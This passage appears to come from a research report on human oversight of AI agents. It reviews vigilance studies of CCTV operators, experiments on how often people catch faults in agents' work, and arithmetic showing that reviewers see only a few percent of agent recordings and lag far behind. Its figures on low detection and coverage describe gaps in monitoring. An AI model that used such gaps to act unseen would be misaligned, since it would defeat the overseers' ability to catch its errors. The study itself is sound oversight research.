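Olsen and Goodrich had robots in mind, whose performance declines gradually when nobody attends to them, but a computer-use agent can do serious damage with one click. At around 400 actions an hour, any of the more than 130 actions it performs in 20 minutes could be a payment to the wrong account. An agent that makes payments may be safe to leave alone only until its next payment, unless the software holds each one for a person's approval. If payments come a minute apart and a check takes five minutes, the fan-out is 1.2, so every agent needs its own supervisor.

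## How much people miss when they watch screens for long periods

A reviewer who gets through four hours of recordings a day will miss some of what happens in them. The share of faults they catch depends on how long they have been watching, how rare faults are, how much is on the screen and whether they know what to look for. Most of what psychologists know about this comes from studies of people watching dials, luggage X-rays or security cameras, so the detection rates may not hold for recordings of AI agents.

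### The fall in detection during a watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and report its rare irregular jumps. They noticed about 85 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 75 percent in the second, and the rate changed little after that. This drop in detection the longer people watch is called the vigilance decrement. *The Human Ceiling*, a white paper by Russell for a company that sells AI monitoring of security cameras, describes Mackworth's test as the first laboratory measurement of the effect.

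Psychologists have since run many similar experiments. Donald reviews them in a South African thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, and reports that detection usually falls during the first 20 to 35 minutes and then levels off. It fell within five minutes in some laboratory tests and didn't fall at all in several complex tasks. The decline may be milder in workplaces, where people get up, talk to colleagues and write reports between spells of watching.

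How much people miss depends heavily on the kind of task. According to Donald's summary of a 1995 meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember, people lost the most ability to tell targets from harmless events when the events came quickly and they had to compare each one with something they remembered. They lost less when they could see both things side by side.

Someone reviewing an agent's session often has to rely on memory. If the instruction contained an account number and the agent enters an account number two minutes later, the reviewer has to remember the first number or go back for it. Software that kept the instruction next to the recording would let the reviewer compare the numbers directly, which should be easier to sustain.

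See and colleagues found that training time, feedback and the total length of the watch had no apparent effect on how much of this ability people lost. Hillstrom and colleagues still advise employers to let new CCTV reviewers practise on footage in which they can miss things, and to tell them when they have missed something. Even if the decline is just as steep, this practice could help, because a reviewer who starts at a higher level may notice more throughout the watch.

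### A 90-minute test of working CCTV operators

Most vigilance experiments use students and very simple displays. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested people who watched cameras for a living. Donald's thesis describes the same experiment in more detail.

The researchers showed 42 operators a 90-minute video of a diamond-processing plant, made from real footage and scenes with actors. Each operator watched one screen without a break and looked for four actions that thieves use to move or hide diamonds: picking one up, kicking it, flicking it with a broom, and swivelling a foot to press it into the sole of a shoe. The video showed these actions 18 times, six in each half hour, for two seconds at most each time. Operators named the action aloud when they saw it, and an assistant wrote down the answer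 and the time.

The operators noticed 55 percent of the targets on average, with the worst noticing 22 percent and the best 94 percent. They averaged about 16 false reports and 10 correct ones each. Detection was 58 percent in the first half hour, 48 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers therefore found no vigilance decrement for the operators as a whole.

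They then gave the test to 31 students with no CCTV experience and divided the operators by type of work. Generalists mostly responded to alarms and looked for large movements, such as a person crawling under a fence. Specialists had to watch for small, quick actions, which was much closer to the experiment's task. The following detection rates come from Donald's averages.

| Group | People | First half hour | Second half hour | Third half hour | Whole video | False reports per person |
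|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 31 | 52% | 35% | 41% | 43% | 7 |
| Generalists | 13 | 58% | 36% | 40% | 44% | 21 |
| Specialists | 29 | 59% | 53% | 69% | 60% | 14 |
| Everyone | 73 | 56% | 42% | 52% | 50% | 12 |

Novices and generalists got clearly worse after the first half hour and didn't recover. Specialists kept up their performance for an hour and then improved.

These patterns are tentative. Everyone saw the clips in the same order, so a few difficult targets in the middle could look like a lapse in attention. Donald tried to make the three half hours equally hard, but had only a handful of pilot viewers to judge by. The participants knew the video would last 90 minutes and could see a clock, so they may have tried harder near the end. Donald had also excluded about 25 operators, mostly generalists, for making too many false reports. When she accounted for the two kinds of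 work, the operators together did show a significant dip in the second half hour, followed by a recovery.

Donald and Donald (2014), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, examined whether the same 73 people had stopped paying attention. The assistants had noted when participants looked away, closed their eyes, fidgeted or seemed glazed. Donald and Donald counted participants as disengaged when these signs coincided with several minutes without any reports. Almost a quarter of participants disengaged at least once in the first half hour, and 62 percent in the second. A third of participants, including about half of the specialists, never showed any signs of disengagement.

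People who disengaged noticed fewer targets. This is partly a result of how disengagement was measured, because someone who misses several targets in a row also makes no reports. But most participants' attention came and went, rather than declining steadily and in the same way for everyone.

Attention therefore does not always collapse. For an employer, the more serious problem may be that all three groups missed more than 40 percent of the targets even in the first half hour, which no schedule of breaks would have prevented.

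### Where the 20-minute figure comes from

Many people in the security business believe that watching screens becomes useless after about 20 minutes. Participants in *How Many Camera Views Can Be Effectively Monitored?*, a forum thread on the trade website IPVM, tried to find the source of this figure, but nobody could name a study that had measured it.

The claim traces back to a guide to school security that Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, wrote for the National Institute of Justice. Green writes that after only 20 minutes of watching monitors, most people's attention has fallen "to well below acceptable levels", according to the text on the US Office of Justice Programs website. The National Institute of Justice announced the guide's publication in September 1999, in *Departments of Justice and Education Release School Security Technology Guide*.

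Green attributes this to experiments at Sandia 20 years earlier, which would put them around 1979. Participants sat at monitors for several hours a day, watching for particular events. But Green doesn't report how many people took part, what they were looking for or how many events they missed, and gives no reference. The summary may well be accurate, but readers have no data to check it against.

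The sentence was widely repeated anyway. Russell found a nearly identical version in 2002 testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. *A Novice Guide towards Human Motion Analysis and Understanding* (2015), a survey of computer-vision research, presents the 20-minute limit as a fact and a reason to automate surveillance. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) makes the same case for automation but refers only to a "relatively short period".

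Russell rejects a more dramatic version of this claim, that viewers miss 45 percent of activity after 12 minutes and 95 percent after 22, because the numbers have no traceable source. His employer sells an alternative to human monitoring and would benefit if the numbers were true, which makes his rejection somewhat more credible.

Detection often starts to fall after about 20 minutes, but people still notice much of what happens after that. Mackworth's observers were still catching about three-quarters of the jumps in the second hour. Rules that limit airport screeners to 20 minutes at a time can be sensible precautions even if longer screening would still be useful.

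### Why people miss more when faults are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated luggage search. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) reports that participants in that experiment missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

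One explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop expecting one, so they need stronger evidence before they report it. They miss more targets but also make fewer false reports. Donald cites later work in which the effect persisted even when people could correct a mistake and search again. Being able to rewind a recording may therefore not solve the problem, because a reviewer who expects an agent to be right has little reason to rewind.

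Airport screeners also misjudge things they can see. In one study Donald cites, these wrong decisions accounted for 60 percent of their detection errors. A reviewer of agents could make the same kind of mistake by noticing an odd payment and assuming there must be a reason for it.

The share of items that contain a fault depends on how much activity the reviewer judges at once. Suppose again that one action in a thousand is a mistake and that an agent performs 400 actions an hour. If the reviewer judges each screenshot separately, one in a thousand contains a fault. For 90-second runs it is about one in a hundred, and for 15-minute runs about one in ten. Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that the reviewer would be more alert when judging the longer runs, although each of those also contains more to check.

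If agents became more reliable, reviewers would miss a larger share of the faults but fewer faults in total, so the company would still be better off. On the luggage figures, a reviewer who watches 1,000 runs misses 16 faults (16 percent) if 100 of the runs contain one, and three (30 percent) if only 10 do.

Some airports try to keep screeners alert by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Donald tested a related idea in the diamond-plant experiment. About two-thirds of the participants watched the video with 12 still pictures briefly inserted, showing either unrelated shapes or people performing the target actions. They noticed most of the pictures but found no more of the real targets than people who saw the plain video. The pictures of target actions appeared to increase false reports among generalists. If a company plants obvious test faults in agents' recordings, its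 reviewers might likewise spot most of the planted faults without finding more of the real ones.

### Watching several pictures at once

Tickner and Poulton's 1973 experiment is the usual source for how many screens a person can watch. Russell reports that viewers noticed about 83 percent of staged events when watching four pictures and 64 percent when watching sixteen.

Sixteen is also the limit most sources recommend, according to *Human Factors of CCTV*. By Russell's figures, a person at that limit would miss more than a third of events, even before getting tired.

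In two experiments published in 2011, people using a simulated security display with multiple camera images worked more efficiently when the arrangement of the images matched the layout of the site. People who work more efficiently may still miss things. In a CCTV study by Stedmon, Harris and Wilson, cited by Näsholm and colleagues, a high percentage of viewers missed a significant event.

A reviewer's load may also depend more on the amount of visual information than on the number of screens. *See no evil*, by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, reviews a 2017 study by Stainer and colleagues in which people detected less when there was more visual information, whether it was in one scene or spread across several. An agent's desktop may show a claims form with forty fields, an email and a spreadsheet. A reviewer watching one such screen could be as overloaded as a guard watching video of several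 quiet corridors.

### Turning the evidence into an average

The formula for effective coverage uses a single detection rate, but a reviewer's rate changes during a watch. If faults are spread evenly through the footage, the right value is the average rate over the time spent watching.

Suppose that a reviewer starts by noticing 80 percent of faults, that this falls steadily to 50 percent over 30 minutes, and that it then stays level. These are illustrative numbers with the general shape of the laboratory results. The average during the first 30 minutes is halfway between 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65. For a watch of T minutes, where T is at least 30, the average is

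d = (30 × 0.65 + (T − 30) × 0.5) ÷ T

Over 90 minutes, this gives an average of (19.5 + 30) ÷ 90 = 0.55. If the reviewer watches in half-hour turns and each break restores the starting rate, the average is 0.65.

| Length of each turn | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.70 |
| 30 minutes | 0.65 |
| 60 minutes | 0.575 |
| 90 minutes | 0.55 |
| 3 hours | 0.525 |

Most of the benefit comes from very short turns. Cutting a three-hour watch to 90 minutes raises the average by only 0.025, because the reviewer still spends most of the time at the lower level.

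Breaks also take time away from watching, so a higher detection rate doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find more faults. The illustrative company's reviewers get through 4 recorded hours in six hours of watching. If they work in 90-minute turns, their detection rate is 0.55, and they catch as many faults as a perfect viewer would in 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 recorded hours. If they instead rest for 10 minutes after every 20 minutes of watching, they lose a third of the six hours and get through only 2.7 recorded hours. They are more alert, with a detection rate of 0.70, but they catch fewer faults, equivalent to 2.7 × 0.70 = 1.9 recorded hours of perfect viewing.

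If reviewers use the ten-minute gaps for notes and other work they would have to do anyway, they can get through about 3.6 recorded hours, equivalent to 2.5 hours of perfect viewing. On these assumptions, reviewers find the most faults when they alternate between watching and other work, and the fewest when they add idle breaks.

The diamond-plant results suggest that the gain from breaks would vary between reviewers. If people could repeat their first half hour after every break, novices' detection rate would rise from 0.43 to 0.52 and generalists' from 0.44 to 0.58. Specialists' rate would fall slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59. Donald and colleagues gave nobody a break, so their experiment can't confirm that a short rest would have this effect.

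The illustrative company's detection rate of 0.5 matches the average for all 73 participants. It is a reasonable starting value, but a company would have good reason to try 0.4 for inexperienced reviewers and 0.6 for people who do similar work every day.

### Applying camera research to agents' recordings

A target in the diamond-plant video disappeared within two seconds, and the viewer couldn't pause or go back. A wrong account number may stay on an agent's screen until the agent submits the form, and a reviewer can stop the recording to check it. Reviewers who know what to compare could do much better than 50 percent on faults like this.

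Boredom may also be less of a problem with replays made from one still per action. Idrees and Shah (2018), in *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision*, attribute many failures to long stretches of video in which little changes, so viewers' minds wander while they keep looking at the screen. These replays leave out most of those stretches, and the pauses between runs also break up the viewing.

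The reviewer's job is also harder because a wrong date in a form is less noticeable than a kick, and the reviewer may need to know the customer's history to recognise the error. Donald and colleagues' participants saw twelve targets an hour, which Donald acknowledges is more than a real plant would have. An agent that got one action in a thousand wrong would make only one mistake every two and a half hours, and the prevalence effect would probably lower the detection rate.

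Participants in the diamond-plant study had to find four actions, and had seen examples of each before they started. The biggest difference when reviewing an agent is that nobody can list every fault in advance. An agent might enter an invoice correctly but also share a private file, change a setting or email the wrong person.

Näsholm and colleagues tested how well people notice things they haven't been told to expect. They asked 171 people, about half of them soldiers who regularly monitored CCTV, to watch an alley and describe any suspicious or aggressive behaviour. During a staged drug deal and bicycle theft, a woman walked into the background for nine seconds. In one version she left a parcel on the ground, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder. Sixty-six percent of participants failed to notice her. Among those who were shown the parcel version,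 55 percent missed her, although a security guard should report an abandoned parcel. The soldiers did no better than the other participants. When the researchers told 20 other people what to look for, all 20 saw it.

Even experts can miss something unexpected. Näsholm and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for signs of disease, and 83 percent didn't report a picture of a gorilla added to the scans. Similarly, a reviewer carefully checking the figures in an invoice could overlook an unrelated message that the agent sent from another window.

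Reviewers may also see everything and still not know whether what they saw is a fault. *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a study in which 12 experienced operators watched 24 short clips and judged whether a crime was about to happen. A crime followed in half of the clips, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The operators were right 55.5 percent of the time and did no better than untrained viewers. People who review agents can at least compare the agent's actions with its instructions, but an instruction such as "sort out this customer's refund" is so vague that they may still not know whether an action is a fault.

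## How well people spot faults in the work of AI agents

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave people AI work with known faults and counted how many they caught. People missed about half of the less obvious faults, even though they checked one short task at a time and faults were common.

### Checking a computer-use agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft that works in a web browser and shows its user a trace of its steps in words and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, who were employees of a large technology company.

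In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The final result was still wrong in 16 of the 31 attempts that finished. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A screen recording would show the two items, but a reviewer would have to compare it with the log to find the error.

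In the second study, participants used three new layouts to judge whether the answers from finished runs were correct. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation layout explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. The specification layout listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent made.

| Layout | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Seconds per wrong answer | Seconds per correct answer |
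|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 | 320 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 | 574 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 | 492 |

Each layout had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of these differences. The flowchart may also have done badly because it draws attention to the agent's process. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price.

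The specification layout was also slow. At the speeds in the table, a reviewer could check about 11 correct answers an hour with the flowchart and 7 with the specification. When nearly all answers are correct, reviewers spend most of their time on correct ones, so flowchart users would find almost as many wrong answers per hour as specification users, despite missing a larger share of the ones they saw.

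For the third study, the researchers combined the best parts of these layouts and compared the result with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely, so many did the task themselves.

The new display raised the share of correct judgments from 73 to 77 percent, which means little with so few participants. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54 percent, with each display. The gain came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary trace.

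The new display did help participants catch errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the display contributed to this by showing a green check mark beside every requirement the agent had counted as met, even when the agent was wrong. Amazon's replay function adds an AI-written summary to each recording, and a summary that repeats the agent's mistakes could mislead reviewers in the same way.

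### Failing to look and misreading the evidence

A reviewer can miss a fault by not looking at it, or by looking at it and misjudging it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separated these cases. Its 36 participants knew at least basic Python programming, and each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

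Participants readily spotted the visible failures, which came with a comment explaining the problem, but they fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 percent). The share fixed ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
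| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants therefore noticed 32 of the 71 defects, or 45 percent, which is closer to a detection rate than the 39 percent they fixed. In 34 of the 39 cases they missed, they had never produced any evidence of the defect. The other five involved misreading.

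In the easiest task, the agent had to total each customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

Someone watching a recording can't run a test like this, because the video shows only what the agent did. If the agent never entered a refund, the reviewer would have to find the mistake by reading the code on the screen. The detection rate for such faults from video alone could be well below 45 percent.

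Participants' confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they had missed something. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they left a silent defect unfixed. The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and logged typing and mouse movements. People who fixed defects moved their eyes less on average, but this pattern disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish successes from failures either.

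Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. An employer could therefore learn more from how long reviews take than from where reviewers look. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar warning sign: reviews get shorter while reviewers keep approving the same share of the work.

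Programming skill and feedback seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and beginners 17 percent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent after it.

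A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, reviewers of reliable agents would often be less careful, because they see long runs of correct work between failures.

### What developers check in their own work

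People in experiments know they are being tested and have little else to do. To study ordinary work, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards and found ways to shorten it. Many read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's changes for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier.

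The experiments suggest that the first two shortcuts are risky. A silent defect passes the tests by definition, and the main reason Magentic-UI's users gave for accepting wrong answers was that the process looked reasonable.

The shortcuts weren't careless. Developers had often broken the work into small pieces and agreed on a plan with the agent beforehand, which made the results easier to check. Some were much stricter when the code had to fit into a larger system, and one read and approved every line. But they mostly gave their agents small tasks, and agents have since taken on much longer ones. People who skim short pieces of work seem unlikely to study hours of video more closely.

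### Watching recordings of an agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most like replay review, described in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each containing one of 16 types of dark pattern, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. On one site, for example, the box for agreeing to share personal data was already ticked.

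Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves. For another eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the task. They could pause the video, approve the agent's actions by letting the video continue, or reject them by skipping the task. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns.

Averaged over the 16 types, participants avoided the manipulation 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when watching Operator. The researchers write that watching the agent helped with 14 types, but their table shows better results for 10, no change for four and worse results for two.

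Operator itself accounts for much of the 85 percent. In an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 types without help and stopped to ask its user about the other five. Those five are the better test of human oversight because the outcome depended on the user.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
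| Pressure to share information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Average | 33% | 54% |

Each figure is based on about 11 people, so one person can change a result by 9 percentage points. Still, it is fairly clear that harm fell overall when people oversaw the agent.

Participants didn't necessarily understand what they had avoided. They often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. When asked whether they had noticed any manipulation, 66 percent said no after watching the agent, compared with 59 percent after working alone. Such caution would benefit a company, but it also means that how often people avoid harm isn't a direct measure of how often they detect manipulation.

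Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product or browser tab Operator had chosen and never considered alternatives. One participant approved the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and decided they were probably too small. The video showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight people said they switched between the two and often missed things. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had done something. A reviewer with both a video and a transcript could also miss things while switching between them, although pausing and rewinding should help.

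### Disagreement about where a run went wrong

Reviewers often disagree about what the fault was, even when they have plenty of time. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 graduate students in computer science study failed runs by teams of agents. The students had practised on 100 runs and knew that every run had failed. They could read the complete log, which averaged 156 steps, with AI-written summaries to help them navigate it. They had to pick the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired, which typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

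Two or more students independently studied 294 of the runs, which gave 310 pairs of answers to compare. The students chose the same step in 40.3 percent of pairs. Their choices were within five steps of each other in 50.3 percent and more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 percent. They agreed on which agent or other part of the system was responsible in 66.1 percent of pairs.

One run shows how such disagreements can arise. A user asked for a three-day trip costing no more than $1,200. At step 73, an agent began noting accommodation prices and treated each nightly price as the total for two nights. At step 74, it made the same mistake with the place it eventually booked, which cost $317 a night. A planning agent then used the wrong total, and a checking agent approved it. Another agent later corrected a sum in the food budget but not the accommodation price. With flights at $596 and two nights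 at $634, the trip cost $1,230 before meals.

The official answer is step 73, but a reviewer could reasonably choose step 74, because that price went into the final plan, or blame the checking agent for approving it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step people pick as decisive often comes after the one where the wrong belief first entered the plan, and that 72 percent of the failed runs it examined contained evidence against the error before the failure happened. A careful reviewer would therefore often have evidence to find, even if it isn't obvious which step to blame.

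This disagreement limits what anyone can claim about detection. Suppose that each reviewer independently has a chance p of choosing the correct step. Two reviewers are then both correct with probability p². They can also agree by choosing the same wrong step, so p² can't be greater than their rate of agreement:

p² ≤ 0.403, so p ≤ 0.63

On these assumptions, the students found the exact step at fault less than two-thirds of the time, even though they had the full log and knew that something had gone wrong. If some runs have no single step at fault, it isn't clear what a detection rate for steps would measure.

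Reviewers can agree more easily that a run failed than on why it failed, because they only have to compare the result with the instruction. Knowing that it failed may be enough to stop a payment or cancel a booking, but correcting the agent requires knowing the cause, and someone who notices that a trip is over budget may still not know why. A company that measures its reviewers' detection rate therefore has to decide whether they must find the cause or only reject the result.

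### A range for the detection rate

In *EduPanel* (2026), which studied a related task, experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors overall, including 29 percent of the smallest and 55 percent of the largest. They also wrongly disagreed with 10 percent of the correct ratings.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of agents on three experiments and detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the worker agents' errors. Those figures understate what the person could have noticed, because other agents also caught errors.

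| Source | Work that people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers from a web agent | Caught 54% |
| Tang and colleagues, five types of dark pattern | Recorded video of an agent | Avoided 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with silent defects | Noticed 45% |
| *EduPanel* | AI ratings of teaching videos | Caught 44% |

These results support using 0.5 as a middle value for the illustrative company's detection rate. Their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers tend to choose faults that are neither trivial nor impossible to find. A company's own mix of faults could be much easier or harder to find.

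A low value of 0.3 is partly measured and partly assumed. Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, but faults in agents' everyday work may be much rarer. In the luggage experiment, detection fell by about a quarter when the share of images with a target dropped from half to one in a hundred. If detection of agents' faults fell by the same proportion, 0.54 would become 0.41, and the 39 percent of wrong answers that people caught with the flowchart would become 29 percent.

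A high value of 0.8 is mostly an assumption. People did about this well on harmful defaults and confusing questions in the Operator videos, and they fixed 75 percent of the refund defects. A company could expect 0.8 overall only if most of its agents' faults were this easy to recognise, perhaps because they produced an error message or an obviously wrong total.

No published study appears to have measured how well people spot faults over several hours of agent recordings. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour and Tang and colleagues' about as long, and both included interviews. Any allowance for the vigilance decrement therefore still rests on studies of people watching dials and cameras.

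The range also depends on reviewers taking enough time. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study spent nearly four minutes on each answer and still missed almost half of the wrong ones. At a review ratio of 1.5, a reviewer would spend only two and a quarter minutes on a 90-second run. Slowing down might raise the detection rate, but the team would review fewer recorded hours.

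A company can replace these values with its own by planting realistic faults in a few ordinary sessions and counting how many its reviewers find. The planted faults would have to be rare and as hard to notice as real ones, or the company would overestimate how many faults its reviewers catch.

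## What share of agent activity can be watched, and what that share can show

The illustrative company's five reviewers review 20 of the 800 hours its 100 agents record each day, so coverage is 2.5 percent. At a detection rate of 0.5, effective coverage is 1.25 percent, so reviewers catch about one fault in 80. Effective coverage would be 0.75 percent at a detection rate of 0.3 and 2 percent at 0.8.

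Companies with larger fleets will probably review a smaller share of agent activity, because they can add agents much more easily than they can hire reviewers. In the table, each agent is active for 8 hours a day and each reviewer covers 4 hours of recordings a day.

| Agents | Reviewers | Recorded hours a day | Hours watched a day | Coverage | Effective coverage at d = 0.3 | At d = 0.5 | At d = 0.8 |
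|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 100 | 5 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 0.75% | 1.25% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.4% |

Watching everything an agent does takes h ÷ q reviewers per agent, which rises from two to six if the agents work around the clock. Few companies would use agents that needed so many reviewers, since one person could usually do the agent's job.

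Of all the inputs, the number of agents can realistically change the most. A company can go from 100 agents to 1,000 without hiring anyone, but it would then need 50 reviewers to keep the same coverage. Running the agents around the clock would cut the share of faults caught to a third. Improving the detection rate can help only a little, because even perfect reviewers would see only 2.5 percent of the illustrative company's footage and so catch only 2.5 percent of its faults.

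The amount of footage each reviewer gets through in a day can also vary widely, from 0.7 hours for the slowest checking to 30 hours for still images at two seconds each. At 30 hours, five reviewers would cover almost 19 percent of the footage and catch more faults than they do now, unless their detection rate fell below about 7 percent. Skimming could therefore work better for conspicuous faults, though probably not for mistyped digits.

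### How much organisations review now

No company appears to have published the share of its AI agents' recordings that people review. The closest first-hand figures come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which records its employees' phone calls with taxpayers. According to the audit report *Data Used to Report Toll-Free Telephone Quality Are Reliable*, the recording system synchronises each call with the employee's on-screen activity. The IRS staff manual *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management* allows reviewers to use the screenshots as well as the sound.

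IRS employees answered 25.3 million calls in the 2018 fiscal year, and the agency's central quality reviewers checked 23,793 of them, or about one in 1,060. Both numbers come from *Telephone Performance Measures Do Not Provide an Accurate Assessment of Service* (2019), an audit by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS. The total share reviewed was higher because managers also review some of their own employees' calls.

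The illustrative company's coverage is more than 25 times the IRS's, but the IRS designed its sample to measure how often employees give correct answers, not to catch every wrong one.

TIGTA checked 227 of the reviewers' evaluations and found 13 inaccurate, or nearly 6 percent. The IRS was reporting that its employees answered correctly in 95 to 96 percent of calls, so the reviewers' errors were about as common as the errors they were measuring.

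Coverage can also fall to zero. In February 2025 the US Department of Education stopped checking the quality of calls between borrowers and the contractors that manage student loans. Officials blamed a lack of staff capacity, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Student Loans* (2026). Michigan Public's *Key oversight helping keep student loan records accurate has stopped* (2026) confirms that the checks had used recordings of the calls.

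Private call centres have similar trouble. ContactBabel's *Quality & Recording* (2026), based on a survey of 207 managers of US contact centres, reports that 96 percent record calls and 72 percent of those record every call. But 73 percent said finding time to analyse their data was a problem. A seller of call-analysis software sponsored the survey, which doesn't report what share of recordings anyone reviews.

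People don't always watch even the recordings they have a specific reason to check. ProctorU, a company that supervises online exams, found that university staff reviewed only about 11 percent of the sessions its software had marked as suspicious, according to eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software driven online proctoring* (2021). The company's announcement, Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI*, cites a separate audit at the University of Iowa that found 14 percent. These were recordings of students, whose teachers had other work to do, so a dedicated review team would probably review a larger share.

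### The backlog when people must watch everything

Suppose a customer insists that someone watch every recording, but the illustrative company still has only five reviewers. The unwatched footage would grow by 780 hours every working day. After a year of 250 working days, the backlog would be 195,000 hours, which the team would need 39 years to watch even if the agents stopped producing more.

If reviewers watch the oldest footage first, they need R ÷ K days to get through each day's recordings. A recording made at the end of day t therefore waits

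delay = t × (R ÷ K − 1)

For the illustrative company, R ÷ K is 40. Reviewers finish the first day's footage 39 working days late and the tenth day's 390 working days late. The delay grows without limit as long as the agents produce more footage than the reviewers can watch. Even 160 reviewers, who could cover 80 percent of the footage, would be 15 days behind after 60 days.

Finding a problem too late can be as bad as never finding it. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a mathematical study of inspections under formal agreements, uses a critical time, which is the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation without defeating the agreement's purpose. For a payment to the wrong account, the critical time might be the few days in which the bank can still recover the money. Reviewers who find the payment a year later can explain the loss but are too late to reverse it.

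Deleting old footage would cap the delay, but not at a useful length. The IRS keeps its call recordings for 60 days, according to TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026). If the illustrative company did the same and its reviewers kept starting with the oldest footage, they would soon be watching recordings that were about to be deleted. They would still cover only 2.5 percent of the footage, and any faults they found would be two months old. If they started with the newest footage, they could watch the same amount within a day of the event. A company that can't watch everything can therefore drop the backlog and choose a fresh sample each day without reducing coverage.

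### The chance of catching an incident

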